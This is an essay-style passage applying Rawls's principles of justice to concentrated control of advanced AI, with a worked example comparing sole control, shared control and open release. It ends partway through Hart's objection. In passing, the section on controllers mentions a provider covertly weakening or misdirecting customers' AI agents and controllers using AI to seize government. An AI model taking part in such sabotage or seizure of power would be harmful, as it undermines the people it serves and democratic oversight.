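# Rawls's Principles of Justice Applied to Concentrated Control of Advanced AI

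## Rawls's principles of justice in outline

John Rawls (1921–2002) was an American political philosopher. In his main book, *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), he asked which principles should govern the main institutions of a society whose members disagree about religion, morality and what makes a life worth living. His answer, which he called justice as fairness, puts equal basic liberties first and a fair chance at desirable positions second. After that, it allows inequalities of wealth and power only if they benefit the worst-off more than any other arrangement would.

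Under concentrated AI control, a small group (the controllers) decides alone how to train the most capable AI systems, who may use them and for what. Some people argue that the controllers may justly hold this power if everyone else, and above all the worst off, ends up richer than under any alternative. This argument sounds Rawlsian because it draws on one clause of one of Rawls's principles, but Rawls ranked that clause last, and it covers other goods besides wealth.

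### Society, citizens and primary goods

Rawls's principles govern a society's basic structure, meaning its main institutions taken together, rather than every choice a person or firm makes. In *The Basic Liberties and Their Priority*, a lecture that revised parts of the book, Rawls (1981) counted among these institutions the constitution, the economic regime and the legal order with its rules of property. People can leave a club or an employer, but Rawls assumes a closed society, which they enter at birth and leave only at death. The only alternatives to cooperating within its basic structure are "unwilling and resentful compliance, or resistance and civil war". Because people cannot leave, the terms of that structure need a stronger justification than terms they agree to voluntarily.

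Rawls holds that citizens have two moral powers. The first is a sense of justice, which is the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation, apply them, and keep to them out of conviction, even when doing so doesn't benefit them. The second is the capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good, meaning a view of what a worthwhile life is. Anyone who has both powers to a minimum degree is an equal citizen. Greater talent can qualify someone for a particular post, but it doesn't raise their civic standing. The controllers' technical skill, however rare, would be a reason to hire them but not to give them more rights than anyone else.

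To compare how citizens fare without judging their ways of life, Rawls uses primary goods, the things people generally need in order to exercise the two powers and pursue whatever aims they have. There are five kinds:

- the basic liberties
- freedom of movement and choice of occupation, with a real range of opportunities to choose from
- the powers that go with responsible offices
- income and wealth
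- the social bases of self-respect, meaning the features of institutions that let citizens feel their own worth and pursue their aims with confidence

Income and wealth together are one of Rawls's five kinds of primary goods. If a household's income triples but its members lose any chance of holding positions of responsibility, the household has gained one primary good and lost another. The list by itself does not determine how to weigh the gain against the loss.

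### The original position

Rawls defends his principles with a thought experiment called the original position, in which imaginary parties, each representing one citizen, must agree on principles for the basic structure. A veil of ignorance hides each citizen's social position, talents and convictions from the party representing them. The parties do know general facts about society and psychology, and that their citizens need primary goods. No party can slant the principles toward the rich, the gifted or the majority faith, because no party knows whether its citizen belongs to any of these groups. Each party seeks only the best for the person it represents, so the fairness of the agreement comes from the limits on what the parties know.

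The parties in the original position choose from a short list of principles drawn from political philosophy: Rawls's two principles, utilitarianism (maximize welfare), perfectionism (promote human excellence) and intuitionism (balance many considerations without a fixed ranking).

*The Argument for Rawls's Principles*, a teaching text from Pomona College, gives the usual reconstruction of how the parties would choose. They compare the worst life possible under each set of principles and pick the set whose worst life is best, a rule known as maximin. This would be an odd rule for daily life, since following it strictly would mean never crossing a road. Rawls thinks it is reasonable for this choice because the parties cannot estimate their chances of landing in any given position, care little for gains above what his principles already guarantee, and could not accept the worst outcomes that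 utilitarianism might permit, such as slavery.

*Justice After Identity* (2026), a paper on language models and impartial judgement, notes that the economist John Harsanyi reached a different result. A chooser who has an equal chance of being anyone, and who maximizes expected utility, ends up a utilitarian. If a society has *n* members with utilities *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, that chooser ranks it by their average, (*u*₁ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*. Suppose one society of three people has utilities 1, 10 and 10, and another has 5, 6 and 6. The averages are 7 and about 5.7, so Harsanyi's chooser prefers the first. Maximin selects the second because its worst-off member has 5 rather than 1. The difference matters for AI because, under Harsanyi's rule, a large enough gain for most people can outweigh almost any loss to a few.

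The Pomona lecturer also doubts Rawls's assumption that the parties care little for gains above the minimum. Primary goods are by definition things everyone wants, and some people may want a lot more of them. One of the lecturer's examples is a person willing to give up some political power for economic gains, which is close to the trade that defenders of concentrated AI control propose.

By 1981 Rawls was relying less on such calculations. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had objected that the book did not sufficiently explain why the parties would put liberty first. Rawls replied that the ranking rests on a conception of citizens as free and equal persons, a conception he called liberal, and not on rational self-interest alone. He also aimed only to show that his principles were better than the traditional alternatives on the list. Defenders of concentrated AI control could therefore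 add a new principle to the list, one that permits trading liberties for large enough gains, and an argument against utilitarianism would not automatically refute it.

### The two principles

The wording of 1981 differs from the book's in one phrase. Under the first principle, everyone has the same right to "a fully adequate scheme of equal basic liberties", provided that the scheme is "compatible with a similar scheme of liberties for all". Rawls specifies the liberties by a list:

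- freedom of thought and conscience
- the political liberties (to vote, to stand for office and to take part in political decisions)
- freedom of association
- the liberty and integrity of the person
- the protections of the rule of law

Rawls also guarantees the fair value of the political liberties, which means that citizens must have a roughly equal chance to hold office and influence decisions, whatever their wealth or social position.

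The first principle in *A Theory of Justice* called for "the most extensive total system" of liberties, which sounds like a quantity to maximize. Hart noticed passages that read as if liberty in general had priority, and Rawls agreed that he had phrased them badly. His revised phrase, "fully adequate," requires protecting the listed liberties well enough for citizens to develop and exercise the two moral powers. The change matters for AI because controllers could have used the old phrase to complain that any rule about who may train or sell a model shrinks the total of liberty. They now have to show that the rule affects a listed liberty.

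Rawls counts a right to personal property as a basic liberty, because people need some material independence, but he excludes both a right to own means of production and an equal right of everyone to share in controlling them. Frontier AI models and the data centers that run them seem to be clear examples of means of production. So those who control them cannot defend their position as a basic liberty of property, and the public cannot use that liberty to demand a share of control. The public has to base its claims on the political liberties or the second principle.

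That principle sets two conditions on social and economic inequalities. First, they must be "attached to offices and positions open to all" under fair equality of opportunity, so that people with the same talent and willingness to use it have the same chance of reaching those positions whatever their social origin. Second, they must benefit the least advantaged members of society as much as possible, a condition called the difference principle. The least advantaged, or worst off, are the group with the lowest expectation of primary goods. Because the benefit to them must be the greatest possible, an arrangement that makes them richer than they are today still fails if another available arrangement would do more for them.

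### Lexical order and the sequence of tests

Rawls ranks these requirements in lexical order, the way a dictionary orders words. Pomona College gives the example that ABC comes before BBBCCC because A comes before B, however many Bs and Cs the longer word contains. Here A stands for liberty, B for fair opportunity and C for the difference principle.

Suppose an imaginary country must choose between two constitutions. Under the first, every adult may vote and the poorest tenth live on $20,000 a year. Under the second, the people of one province lose the vote and the poorest tenth live on $30,000. The first ranks higher under Rawls's order, and still would if the $30,000 were $3 million, because income is not compared until the liberties are equal. Under a weighted score that treated the vote as worth some finite *V* dollars, the second would rank higher once the extra income exceeded *V*.

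Formally, the principles rank arrangements by three values, in order of priority: *L* for liberties, *O* for opportunity and *D* for the position of the worst off. Arrangement *a* ranks above arrangement *b* if *L*ₐ > *L*ᵦ; if the *L* values are equal and *O*ₐ > *O*ᵦ; or if *L* and *O* are both equal and *D*ₐ > *D*ᵦ. Total wealth is not one of the values because Rawls puts efficiency and the sum of advantages below both principles.

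Rawls gives an example close to the AI case. A society may not deny some groups equal political liberties on the ground that they might block policies needed for efficiency and growth. This applies even when those groups would themselves benefit from the policies.

The phrase "fully adequate" mostly answers the worry that, under a strict ranking, any small gain in liberty would override every other concern. Once everyone has an adequate and equal scheme of liberties, *L* is at its maximum and the lower-ranked requirements decide. Rawls also limits the priority of liberty to reasonably favorable conditions, in which a society could establish and exercise the basic liberties if the political will existed. He thought that the United States of 1981 met this condition, and that a society need not be especially rich to meet it.

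For an arrangement of control over AI, the theory yields the following procedure.

1. Check that reasonably favorable conditions hold. If they do not, a society may limit liberties only as far as it must to bring those conditions about.
2. Ask whether every citizen keeps an equal and fully adequate scheme of basic liberties.
3. Ask whether the political liberties keep their fair value.
4. Ask whether equally talented and willing people have the same chance of reaching the posts that the arrangement creates, the controlling posts included.
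5. Among the arrangements still standing, find the one that gives the least advantaged the best prospects in primary goods.
6. Test the result against the claims of people in other countries and of later generations, and ask whether citizens could live with it once they knew their own place.

An arrangement that fails step 2, 3 or 4 is ruled out, whatever it would achieve at step 5. The defenders' argument begins at step 5. Step 6 also matters because, in the book's final wording, the difference principle must be consistent with the just savings principle, the rule for how much each generation must set aside for later ones.

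### Rawls in writing on AI

Rawls said little about technology. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel (2022) counts three mentions of it in *A Theory of Justice*. Gabriel, a research scientist at DeepMind, argues that the basic structure now consists of people and technical systems working together, and that AI increasingly shapes how it operates. Courts use risk scores in bail and parole decisions, welfare offices use algorithms to decide who is eligible, and lenders use algorithms to price loans. These tools change the institutions that use them. For example, when a lender charges someone more because of a poor credit score, the more expensive loan makes default more likely.

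Principles of justice apply to the basic structure for two reasons, and Gabriel argues that both extend to such systems. First, many separate transactions, each fair enough on its own, can add up to inequalities that leave some people with no real choice but to accept what the powerful offer. Institutions must keep correcting for this, and algorithms now either help with that work or undo it. Second, the basic structure deeply affects people's life chances from the start, as do systems that help decide who gets a loan, a job or parole. Gabriel concludes that AI in these roles must be open to public justification, respect the basic liberties, support fair opportunity and do as much for the worst off as any alternative design could. Private innovation followed by redistribution does not meet this standard, because some inequalities are easier to prevent in the design than to repair later, and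 a cash transfer may do nothing for self-respect.

Gabriel writes about systems in use, not about who controls them, and is unsure how far the argument extends beyond major institutions. Still, the argument is easy to apply to control, because if principles of justice must apply to a parole algorithm, they must also apply to the power to decide alone how all such algorithms work and which courts may have them. Gabriel comes closest to discussing control when drawing on the political theorist Langdon Winner to argue that, without a right to influence technologies with great impact, citizens would cede too much control over the future to private actors.

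Most other Rawlsian work on AI concerns fairness in algorithms, and some of it tries to build the difference principle into a single system. This can leave everyone worse off. Suppose two programs each allocate benefits between Ana and Ben. The first can give them 1 and 9, or 2 each; the second can give them 9 and 1, or 2 each. Maximin applied to each program separately picks the equal split both times, so Ana and Ben end with 4 each, whereas the two unequal splits together would have given them 10 each. Rawls's principles are meant for institutions taken as one system, and a test of who controls AI should be applied in the same way.

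Other writers borrow different parts of the theory:

- Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI* describes five studies, with 2,508 participants, that used the veil of ignorance to find fair principles for AI.
- *Artificial Persons* (2026) asks whether AI systems could have the two moral powers themselves.
- *Agentic Inequality* (2025) discusses a proposal to treat access to AI agents of decent quality as a primary good.
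- *The Singularity Is a Veil of Ignorance*, a forum post, likens uncertainty about an AI future to the original position, though anyone who already controls a leading system knows rather a lot about their own place.
- Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, gives Rawls a paragraph on how AI affects disadvantaged groups and does not apply the two principles to control.

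Little has been written about control itself, even in 2025 and 2026. The closest academic treatment is Westerstrand's *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems* (2025), which argues that power over people's lives has moved from democratic institutions to technology companies. One of its cases is COMPAS, a program that US courts used to predict reoffending. When journalists at ProPublica found that the program overestimated the risk for black defendants, the company that made it replied that it had used a different measure of fairness. The company, rather than a court or legislature, had therefore decided what fairness meant in the program.

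Westerstrand infers that such companies belong to the basic structure, while others would include only institutions with legal power to coerce. This disagreement matters less for concentrated AI control, because the laws of property and contract that let a company hold such power are part of the basic structure on either view. Westerstrand then proposes a framework for company governance that includes technical checks, staff training, leadership commitment, and consultation with regulators and citizens. The framework would help controllers use their power better, but it isn't a test of whether they should be allowed to have it.

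Huang and Manning, in *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, address control through ownership, drawing on Rawls's idea of a property-owning democracy, in which capital and skills are spread widely from the start. They want to spread access to AI in the same way before the gains concentrate. They warn that by the time large payments become necessary, the people who control the AI economy may be strong enough to escape the taxes that would fund those payments. This is a forecast backed by historical analogies such as the Medici and the robber barons, but it raises a central problem for any promise to pay later.

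Several writers who focus on power use other theories instead of Rawls's. *Digital Domination* (2025) uses the republican idea of liberty, which holds that unaccountable power over people is wrong even if no one exercises it. *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (2025) builds on "power-sharing liberalism", an approach associated with the political philosopher Danielle Allen. Levi reports in *And Democracy for All* that Allen objects to Rawls making political liberties secondary to liberties such as conscience and to material needs. Rawls's 1981 lecture supports only part of this objection. He allows that the political liberties may be valuable mainly as a means of protecting the other liberties, but he gives them the same priority over material gains as the others.

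The case for using Rawls on this question is that his theory gives a definite weight to the best point made by defenders of concentrated control, the gain to the worst off, and ranks it against the liberties and opportunities that might be lost. Others reject the framework mainly because a theory built on idealized free and equal citizens may not explain what is wrong with institutions that grew out of conquest, slavery and exclusion, an objection that *Justice After Identity* also records.

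## Stating the proposal: who controls the AI, who is paid and what the alternatives are

The claim that concentrated AI control benefits everyone is too vague to test. It could mean only that nobody ends up poorer than today, which many arrangements would achieve if AI makes the economy grow fast. The difference principle calls for a comparison with the alternatives. That comparison requires knowing which decisions the controllers make, what they pay and to whom, and what the alternatives would pay.

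### What the controllers control

People who talk about controlling AI may mean any of four things:

- ownership, which is a claim on the profits, usually through shares
- training aims, meaning what the systems learn to do, what they refuse and whose instructions they follow
- access, meaning who may use which systems, at what price, and whom the provider can cut off
- use by police and armed forces

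Concentrated control of AI covers decisions about what it is trained to do, who can access it and how it is used, including by police and armed forces. This control does not depend on ownership. A ministry could make all these decisions without owning any shares, and millions of people could own shares in a company without having a say in how its AI is built or used. Distributing shares therefore spreads income but may leave control unchanged.

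Once people and firms cannot do without AI systems, whoever controls access to those systems has power over them. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, points out that a provider could punish a customer by cutting off its leading models. It could also quietly weaken or misdirect the customer's AI agents, which the customer might never be able to prove.

Police and military use of AI could remove a check on governments, which have always needed people to carry out their orders, because some of those people refuse unlawful ones. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, fears in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a fully automated drone army would obey such orders. He would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the country and suggests that a court or legal panel might hold an off switch for the rest. He would also give anyone facing legal or regulatory action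 by the government a right to AI at least as capable as the government's.

A country could adopt all of that and still leave training to one company, or it could have a public body set the training aims and still let the army use the systems as it liked. A defender of concentrated control should say which of these decisions the controllers need to make to produce the promised gains. Even if they need to run the training, they may not need to decide what the police may do.

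### Who holds control in late 2026

No single group controls all advanced AI in late 2026. Fortune (2026) names OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI as Anthropic's competitors, and a customer unhappy with one company can switch to another. Within a company, however, very few people may have the final say. Anthropic is a well-documented case because it sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to disclose who holds the votes.

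Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that one share has 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, but no right to profits. The seven founders own the entity that holds this share. The shares on sale to the public can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote in total, so an investor who bought all of them would still lose a vote against the founders. The founders' share follows the public's vote only if most of the founders cannot agree.

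Another single share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose job is to hold the company to its mission, elect a majority of the board. In October the trust had four members and one empty seat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Seven founders and four trustees therefore have most of the say over who sits on the board. The founders could give away 98% of their shares without losing that say.

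When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the company's equity and the power to appoint its board.

Governments can also constrain these companies, and courts can overrule governments. According to a timeline in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a federal court in California ruled in August 2026 that the US Department of War had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic by imposing a supply-chain designation on it. So Anthropic's founders hold concentrated power inside their company but do not decide alone for the country. The proposal would concentrate power further by removing both the competitors and the outside checks.

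### What companies and governments have offered to share

Anthropic has put about 5% of its shares, or 846.8 million, into a Public Benefit Fund. These shares carry almost no votes. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the stock closed at $88.91 on November 20, which makes the fund's holding worth about $75 billion. Divided among 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States, that would be a one-time payment of about $220 each. Each of the seven founders has also pledged to give away 80% of a holding of about 240 million shares. At the same price, their pledges are worth about $119 billion in total, or $350 per person. These gifts are large for philanthropy, but the amounts per person are small compared with an income, and neither the fund nor the pledges promise cash to residents.

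Public wealth funds could be bigger. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* quotes an April 2026 policy paper in which OpenAI called for a fund that "provides every citizen—including those not invested in financial markets" with a stake. The fund would pay its proceeds directly to citizens. On the web page presenting the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls its ideas "a starting point for discussion". The money it offers alongside them is for research, in grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in credits for using its models.

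By July OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that each leading AI company give the US government 5% of its equity, according to Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. President Trump had been exploring public stakes in AI companies since June, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the public stake to be 50%. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, noted at the time that no legal mechanism existed for such a transfer. In October Cameron (2026), a critic of the idea, was still discussing it as a proposal in *Silicon Valley Socialism*. Cameron cites a value of $7 trillion for the Sanders fund. An annual payout of 4% from a fund that size would give each of 340 million residents about $820.

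The other route is cash payments funded by taxes. Amodei suggests a universal basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, funded by taxing the relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company text with the same title as his essay, lists basic income, wealth funds and equity-sharing as possible responses to unprecedented unemployment, though the company admits that it is "less certain about the right answers here". Neither text gives an amount per person.

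According to The Decoder, OpenAI's paper treats access to AI as basic to taking part in the economy, like literacy or electricity. A right to use a system is worth having, but it does not include a say in how the system works or who else may use it.

Most of these offers would share income or use and leave the decisions with the companies. A public stake of 50% might be an exception if it came with votes, though Anthropic's share structure shows how a company can sell most of its equity and keep the votes. Amodei also wants independent testers to examine the most powerful models and the government to be able to block a release over four specified dangers, including biological weapons and loss of control. He doubts that anyone can safely entrust AI entirely to "either governments or companies", so he is not defending sole control, even though he runs a company whose founders have unusual power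 over it. The proposal tested in the following sections separates income from control more completely than anything a major AI company has put forward, and it is much more generous.

### How AI markets could concentrate

Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, describes how concentrated control of advanced AI could arise without anyone planning it, through a series of decisions that each look sensible. His account depends on advanced AI continuing to need huge investment and knowledge that companies keep secret. He presents this outcome as a tail risk, meaning that it is unlikely but would be very bad.

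1. Governments want economic growth and fear falling behind rival countries. They exempt AI companies from rules on land use, energy, intellectual property and data protection.
2. The state then helps to finance the leading companies, limits competition among them so that they can invest and keep ahead, and protects their models from theft. Company and state merge into what Carvalho calls the AI complex.
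3. With state backing, these companies can borrow more cheaply than others. They buy up energy suppliers, chip makers and firms that build AI products.
4. Firms outside the complex lay off staff and reorganize their work around AI. Once they cannot easily go back, the AI companies raise prices and take most of the profit. Economists call this a hold-up problem.
5. Economic power turns into political power. The AI companies can spend more on lobbying and persuasion. As people lose their jobs, income tax revenue falls just when more people need support, so the government has to strike a deal with the one sector that can still pay. That sector gains influence over what the state spends money on.

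Suppose an accounting firm with 200 employees replaces 150 of them with AI agents, saving $15 million a year before paying for the agents. The agents cost $3 million in the first year, but two years later the provider charges $14 million. The firm pays because hiring and training 150 accountants would take too long and its competitors use the same agents. Almost all of the saving now goes to the AI company. The provider couldn't charge this much if another company offered equally good agents for less, which is why Carvalho emphasizes the number of leading companies.

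He also considers what would happen if advanced AI were cheap. He was writing just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an openly available model that came close to the leading American ones at much lower cost. If that trend continued, any country could run its own systems, and a threat to cut off access would lose its force. Even so, the profits might go to a few companies that build popular applications on the models, or the government might cite security to restrict who can develop AI, which would protect the leaders from competition.

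By late 2026 the costs at the frontier fit Carvalho's expensive case better. Anthropic's filing includes $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*), and Mowshowitz puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Few newcomers could match either figure. The financing, however, has not followed Carvalho's route. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sale, and suppliers bought shares in the AI company instead of the other way round. Google paid about $10 billion, and Broadcom, which sells Anthropic computing equipment and offers to lend it money for the bills, paid about $1 billion. Owners, lenders and suppliers are still closely linked, but the state did not have to bring them together.

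### Choosing the comparison

Carvalho does not think concentration is unavoidable. If it were, sole control would win by default, because there would be nothing to compare it with. He proposes a competition policy that limits how much economic control a company can accumulate, stronger democratic institutions, and separate AI systems for advanced countries outside the United States. If measures like these can work, defenders of sole control have to show that it does better than these alternatives would.

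Comparing the proposal with the present would be far too easy a test. Suppose the worst off live on $15,000 a year today, and AI could pay for much more. Controllers who raised that to $16,000 and kept the rest could truthfully say that everyone had gained, but they would still fail Rawls's test if another arrangement could give the worst off $40,000. Economists also judge efficiency by comparing an outcome with what is possible, rather than with what people have now. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, call an outcome inefficient if some other possible outcome would be better for at least one person and worse for nobody.

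The alternatives must be feasible, so someone must be able to describe how their institutions would work, what they would cost and why they would last. A critic cannot refute the case for sole control by imagining a parliament that never makes mistakes and pays everyone $100,000. But the controllers' refusal to accept an alternative would not make it infeasible. If it did, any group in power could pass the test by blocking every other option. Rawls similarly asks whether a society could establish the basic liberties if the political will existed.

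Let *F* be the set of feasible arrangements and *w*(*a*) the yearly income of the worst off under arrangement *a*. The claim about income holds if *w*(sole control) ≥ *w*(*a*) for every *a* in *F*. One feasible arrangement with a higher *w* is enough to refute it.

### The running example

A hypothetical country of 340 million people has to choose among three arrangements for advanced AI. Under sole control, 1,000 controllers decide what the systems are trained to do, who can access them and how they are used. Under shared control, an elected legislature sets the rules on training aims, access and use, and can replace the people who run the systems. Under open release, developers publish their most capable models so that anyone with enough computing power can run and change them.

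| | Sole control | Shared control | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment to each resident (all that the worst off have) | $60,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 |
| Yearly income of each of the richest 1,000 people | $1 billion | $10 million | $5 million |
| Yearly chance of an AI catastrophe | 1% | 1.5% | 4% |

Under sole control, the richest 1,000 are the controllers. Other residents may have earnings on top of the payment, but the worst off do not. A dollar buys the same amount under all three arrangements. The figures leave out people in other countries. The lower payment under shared control is also an assumption, and it may be avoidable.

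All the numbers are invented, and they favor the defenders of sole control. Paying 340 million people $60,000 each would cost $20.4 trillion a year, almost three times the entire value of the fund Sanders proposed. The example also assumes the payments arrive every year. Carvalho would doubt this, since he argues that an elite with AI and robots to do its work would no longer have a material reason to care about everyone else's health or welfare.

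The catastrophe figures reflect an argument that defenders often make, that sole control is safer. Bostrom and colleagues warn that developers racing to be first may skimp on safety, and that AI could lead to weapons that are cheap and easy to build. They mention centralizing control of a dangerous technology as one way to prevent disaster. Small differences in yearly risk build up over time. If the chance of a catastrophe in each year is *p*, the chance of at least one in ten years is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, or about 10% under sole control, 14% under shared control and 34% under open release.

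Judged by income alone, sole control is the best option. The worst off get $20,000 a year more than under shared control and twice as much as under open release, and the people at the top are richer too. The payments and the incomes of the richest 1,000 total about $21.4 trillion under sole control, $13.6 trillion under shared control and $10.2 trillion under open release. Utilitarians who measured welfare by money would therefore choose sole control, as would someone who looked only at the income of the worst off.

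Sole control is also by far the most unequal arrangement. A controller receives nearly 17,000 times as much as one of the worst off, while the richest under shared control receive 250 times as much. A critic who cares only about the size of this gap has to explain to the poorest residents why they should give up a third of their income to narrow it, which the difference principle does not require.

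The table leaves out who governs the country, and sole control could take two forms:

- Sole control without elections: the controllers make the laws as well as running the AI. Residents receive their $60,000 but cannot vote the controllers out or stand against them.
- Sole control with elections: the constitution stays as it was. Residents vote, stand for office, publish and protest, and courts hear their cases. The controllers run the AI under a license that leaves every decision about it to them. The legislature has the legal power to revoke the license, though it would be acting against the people who finance every household's income.

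Companies that offer to share wealth assume that elections will continue, so the version with elections is closer to what a defender is likely to propose. The version without elections could still come about if the controllers used AI to take over the government. The worst off receive $60,000 a year in both versions, so someone who judged by income alone would have no reason to prefer the one with elections.

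## Whether larger payments can buy basic liberties

Suppose that sole control of advanced AI, without elections, pays every resident $60,000 a year, while shared control, with elections, pays $40,000. To make sole control as attractive as possible, suppose also that whoever has it respects all of Rawls's basic liberties except the political ones. Residents can worship, speak and form associations as they please, and courts protect them from arbitrary arrest.

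### What the priority of liberty forbids

According to Rawls, the basic liberties have "an absolute weight with respect to reasons of public good". For example, a government at war may not draft only certain groups to minimize disruption to society. But when two basic liberties clash, a society may limit one to protect the other, provided that the resulting scheme is the same for everyone. An argument for ending elections because AI is dangerous would have to show that doing so protects another basic liberty. An argument from higher incomes can't use this exception, because income is not a basic liberty.

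Rawls also distinguishes regulating a liberty from restricting it. People can't all speak at once, so a debate needs rules of order. A chair who gives each speaker three minutes regulates speech, while one who forbids them to defend a certain doctrine restricts it. Each liberty has a "central range of application", the part citizens need to develop and exercise their two moral powers, and regulation must leave that part intact. An elected legislature could limit how many AI-written comments one person may submit to a public consultation, so that officials have time to read everyone's. Banning proposals to replace the controllers would restrict speech. Ending elections removes the central range of the political liberties. The controllers could still hold consultations and opinion polls, but they could ignore the results.

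The rule still applies if the residents who lose the vote are also the ones who get the money. Rawls writes that it holds even when those who gain are "the same persons whose liberties are limited or denied".

Residents cannot waive the rule either, because Rawls holds that the basic liberties are inalienable. An agreement to give one up has no legal force, even if it was rational and voluntary. Someone may promise a friend never to vote again, but the state will not enforce the promise. Rawls cites Montesquieu, who thought selling one's citizenship was too extravagant an act to attribute to anyone, since citizenship must be worth more to the seller than any price. A contract that paid a resident $20,000 a year for their vote would be void, even if 340 million residents signed one.

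### Rawls's reasons for the rule

Rawls bases the rule on the two moral powers. He starts with the capacity to form, revise and pursue a view of the good life, and uses freedom of conscience as his main case. If the parties in the original position allowed less freedom to minority faiths, each would be betting that the citizen it represents belongs to the majority. Rawls thinks anyone willing to make that bet does not understand what a conviction is. People also need room to make mistakes and change course, because their present way of life may not be the best for them. Many also want to have reasoned their way to how they live rather than simply inherited it.

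The other power, the sense of justice, gives him three more reasons:

- Citizens who can rely on one another to act justly need fewer punishments to keep society stable, and Rawls thinks that principles which openly protect everyone's liberties are the most likely to win this kind of support.
- People who doubt their own worth lose the will to pursue their aims, and citizens support one another's self-respect by publicly guaranteeing the same liberties to all.
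- A society can resemble an orchestra, in which each musician masters one instrument and depends on the others for the music, but people will see its achievements as shared only if its terms are fair to each of them.

These reasons support freedom of conscience more strongly than they support the vote, because a resident without a vote can still practice a religion or leave it. Rawls therefore also defends the political liberties as "essential institutional means" of securing the other liberties. A defender of concentrated control who offers to keep every liberty except the political ones is challenging the part of the theory with the least direct support.

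Self-respect is a harder problem for that defender. Under sole control without elections, the law divides the country into 1,000 people who rule and everyone else. In section 82 of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls calls a subordinate rank in public life humiliating. The defender could answer that residents compare themselves with their neighbors, who have no vote either. Rawls discusses a similar answer for feudal and caste societies, where people compare themselves only with others of their own rank and believe the ranks are part of the natural order. He replies that a just society may not depend on false beliefs. The defender's answer therefore works only if residents know that the controllers rule because they hold the AI systems and still do not feel inferior.

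### Whether liberty matters more as people get richer

Section 82 of the 1971 edition of *A Theory of Justice* contained an argument that seems to fit an AI boom well. *Hart on Rawls on Liberty*, a Pomona College handout, quotes the passage. As living conditions improve, Rawls wrote, the "marginal significance" of still more wealth and social advantage falls compared with people's interest in liberty. People satisfy their most urgent wants first, so later growth meets less urgent ones. Meanwhile, they become better able to use their liberties and want more say over the rules they live under. Beyond some point, it becomes irrational for the parties to accept less liberty for more wealth.

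If this is right, wealth from AI strengthens the case for elections. Raising the income of the worst off from $20,000 to $40,000 might pay for secure housing and dental care, while the next $20,000 would go to less urgent things. Once their income reached $400,000, another $20,000 would hardly matter.

However, richer controllers can also make larger offers. Economists often assume that the value of income grows with its logarithm, so each doubling is worth the same. Raising an income from $40,000 to $60,000 adds ln(60,000/40,000), or about 0.41, and raising one from $400,000 to $600,000 adds the same amount, because each dollar matters less but there are ten times as many. If the vote is worth a fixed amount *v* on this scale, the controllers can always make up for its loss by raising a $40,000 income to a little more than 40,000 × *e*ᵛ dollars.

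Rawls's 1971 argument, with its phrase "beyond some point", requires the value of income to have a ceiling. Suppose that an income of *y* dollars has the value −20,000/*y*, which approaches zero but never reaches it, and that the vote is worth 0.6. For people on $20,000, whose income has a value of −1, a payment that raises their income above $50,000 makes up for losing the vote. For people on $40,000, the value is −0.5, so even unlimited wealth can add no more than 0.5, and no payment is enough. The argument works if the value of income follows this formula but fails if it follows the logarithm, which has no ceiling. AI could also move the ceiling. If it led to expensive treatments that added decades of healthy life, the next $20,000 might be as urgent as the first.

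Rawls gave up the argument for another reason. In a footnote to the 1981 lecture, he lists it as an error because the idea of diminishing marginal significance conflicts with the idea that a free person's interests form a hierarchy. The 1999 edition omits the passage and relies on the hierarchy instead. The parties first secure their highest-order interest in shaping and revising their aims freely, and only then seek the means to pursue those aims. Rawls keeps a remark, credited to Mill, that these interests grow more intense as society becomes able to satisfy them. But wealth now matters mainly because people need a certain amount of it before they can use their liberties.

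Whether controllers could justify suspending elections until the country is richer depends on how much wealth people need before the basic liberties take priority. In *Rawls's Defense of the Priority of Liberty*, the political theorist Taylor (2003) distinguishes three possible thresholds. The lowest is enough wealth to run courts and police that protect the liberties. The middle one is enough for citizens to form plans of life, which takes schools, media and some leisure. The highest is enough for them to carry out those plans, with professional training, money to start businesses, and grants for art and science. A defender of sole control would prefer the highest, because there will always be more plans to fund. Taylor argues for the middle one because the liberties protect people's ability to form and revise their aims. Once people can do that, getting richer is no longer a reason to suspend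 the liberties. A country that can pay every resident $40,000 under an elected government has surely reached the middle threshold.

### Hart's two worst positions

Hart's objection applies Rawls's own maximin rule by comparing the worst position with and without the priority of liberty. Without the priority, a society may give up political liberties for wealth, and the worst-off person is someone who longs to use the lost liberties and cares nothing for the money. With it, the worst-off person is someone at the bottom of the economy, in a society just prosperous enough for the priority to apply, "who would gladly surrender the political liberties for a greater advance in material prosperity", as the handout quotes Hart.

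In the running example, these two people are Nora and Sam. Under sole control without elections, Nora receives $60,000 and has no use for the last $20,000. She wants to run for the legislature, but there isn't one. Under shared control, Sam receives $40,000, never votes, and would much rather have a bigger apartment for his children.

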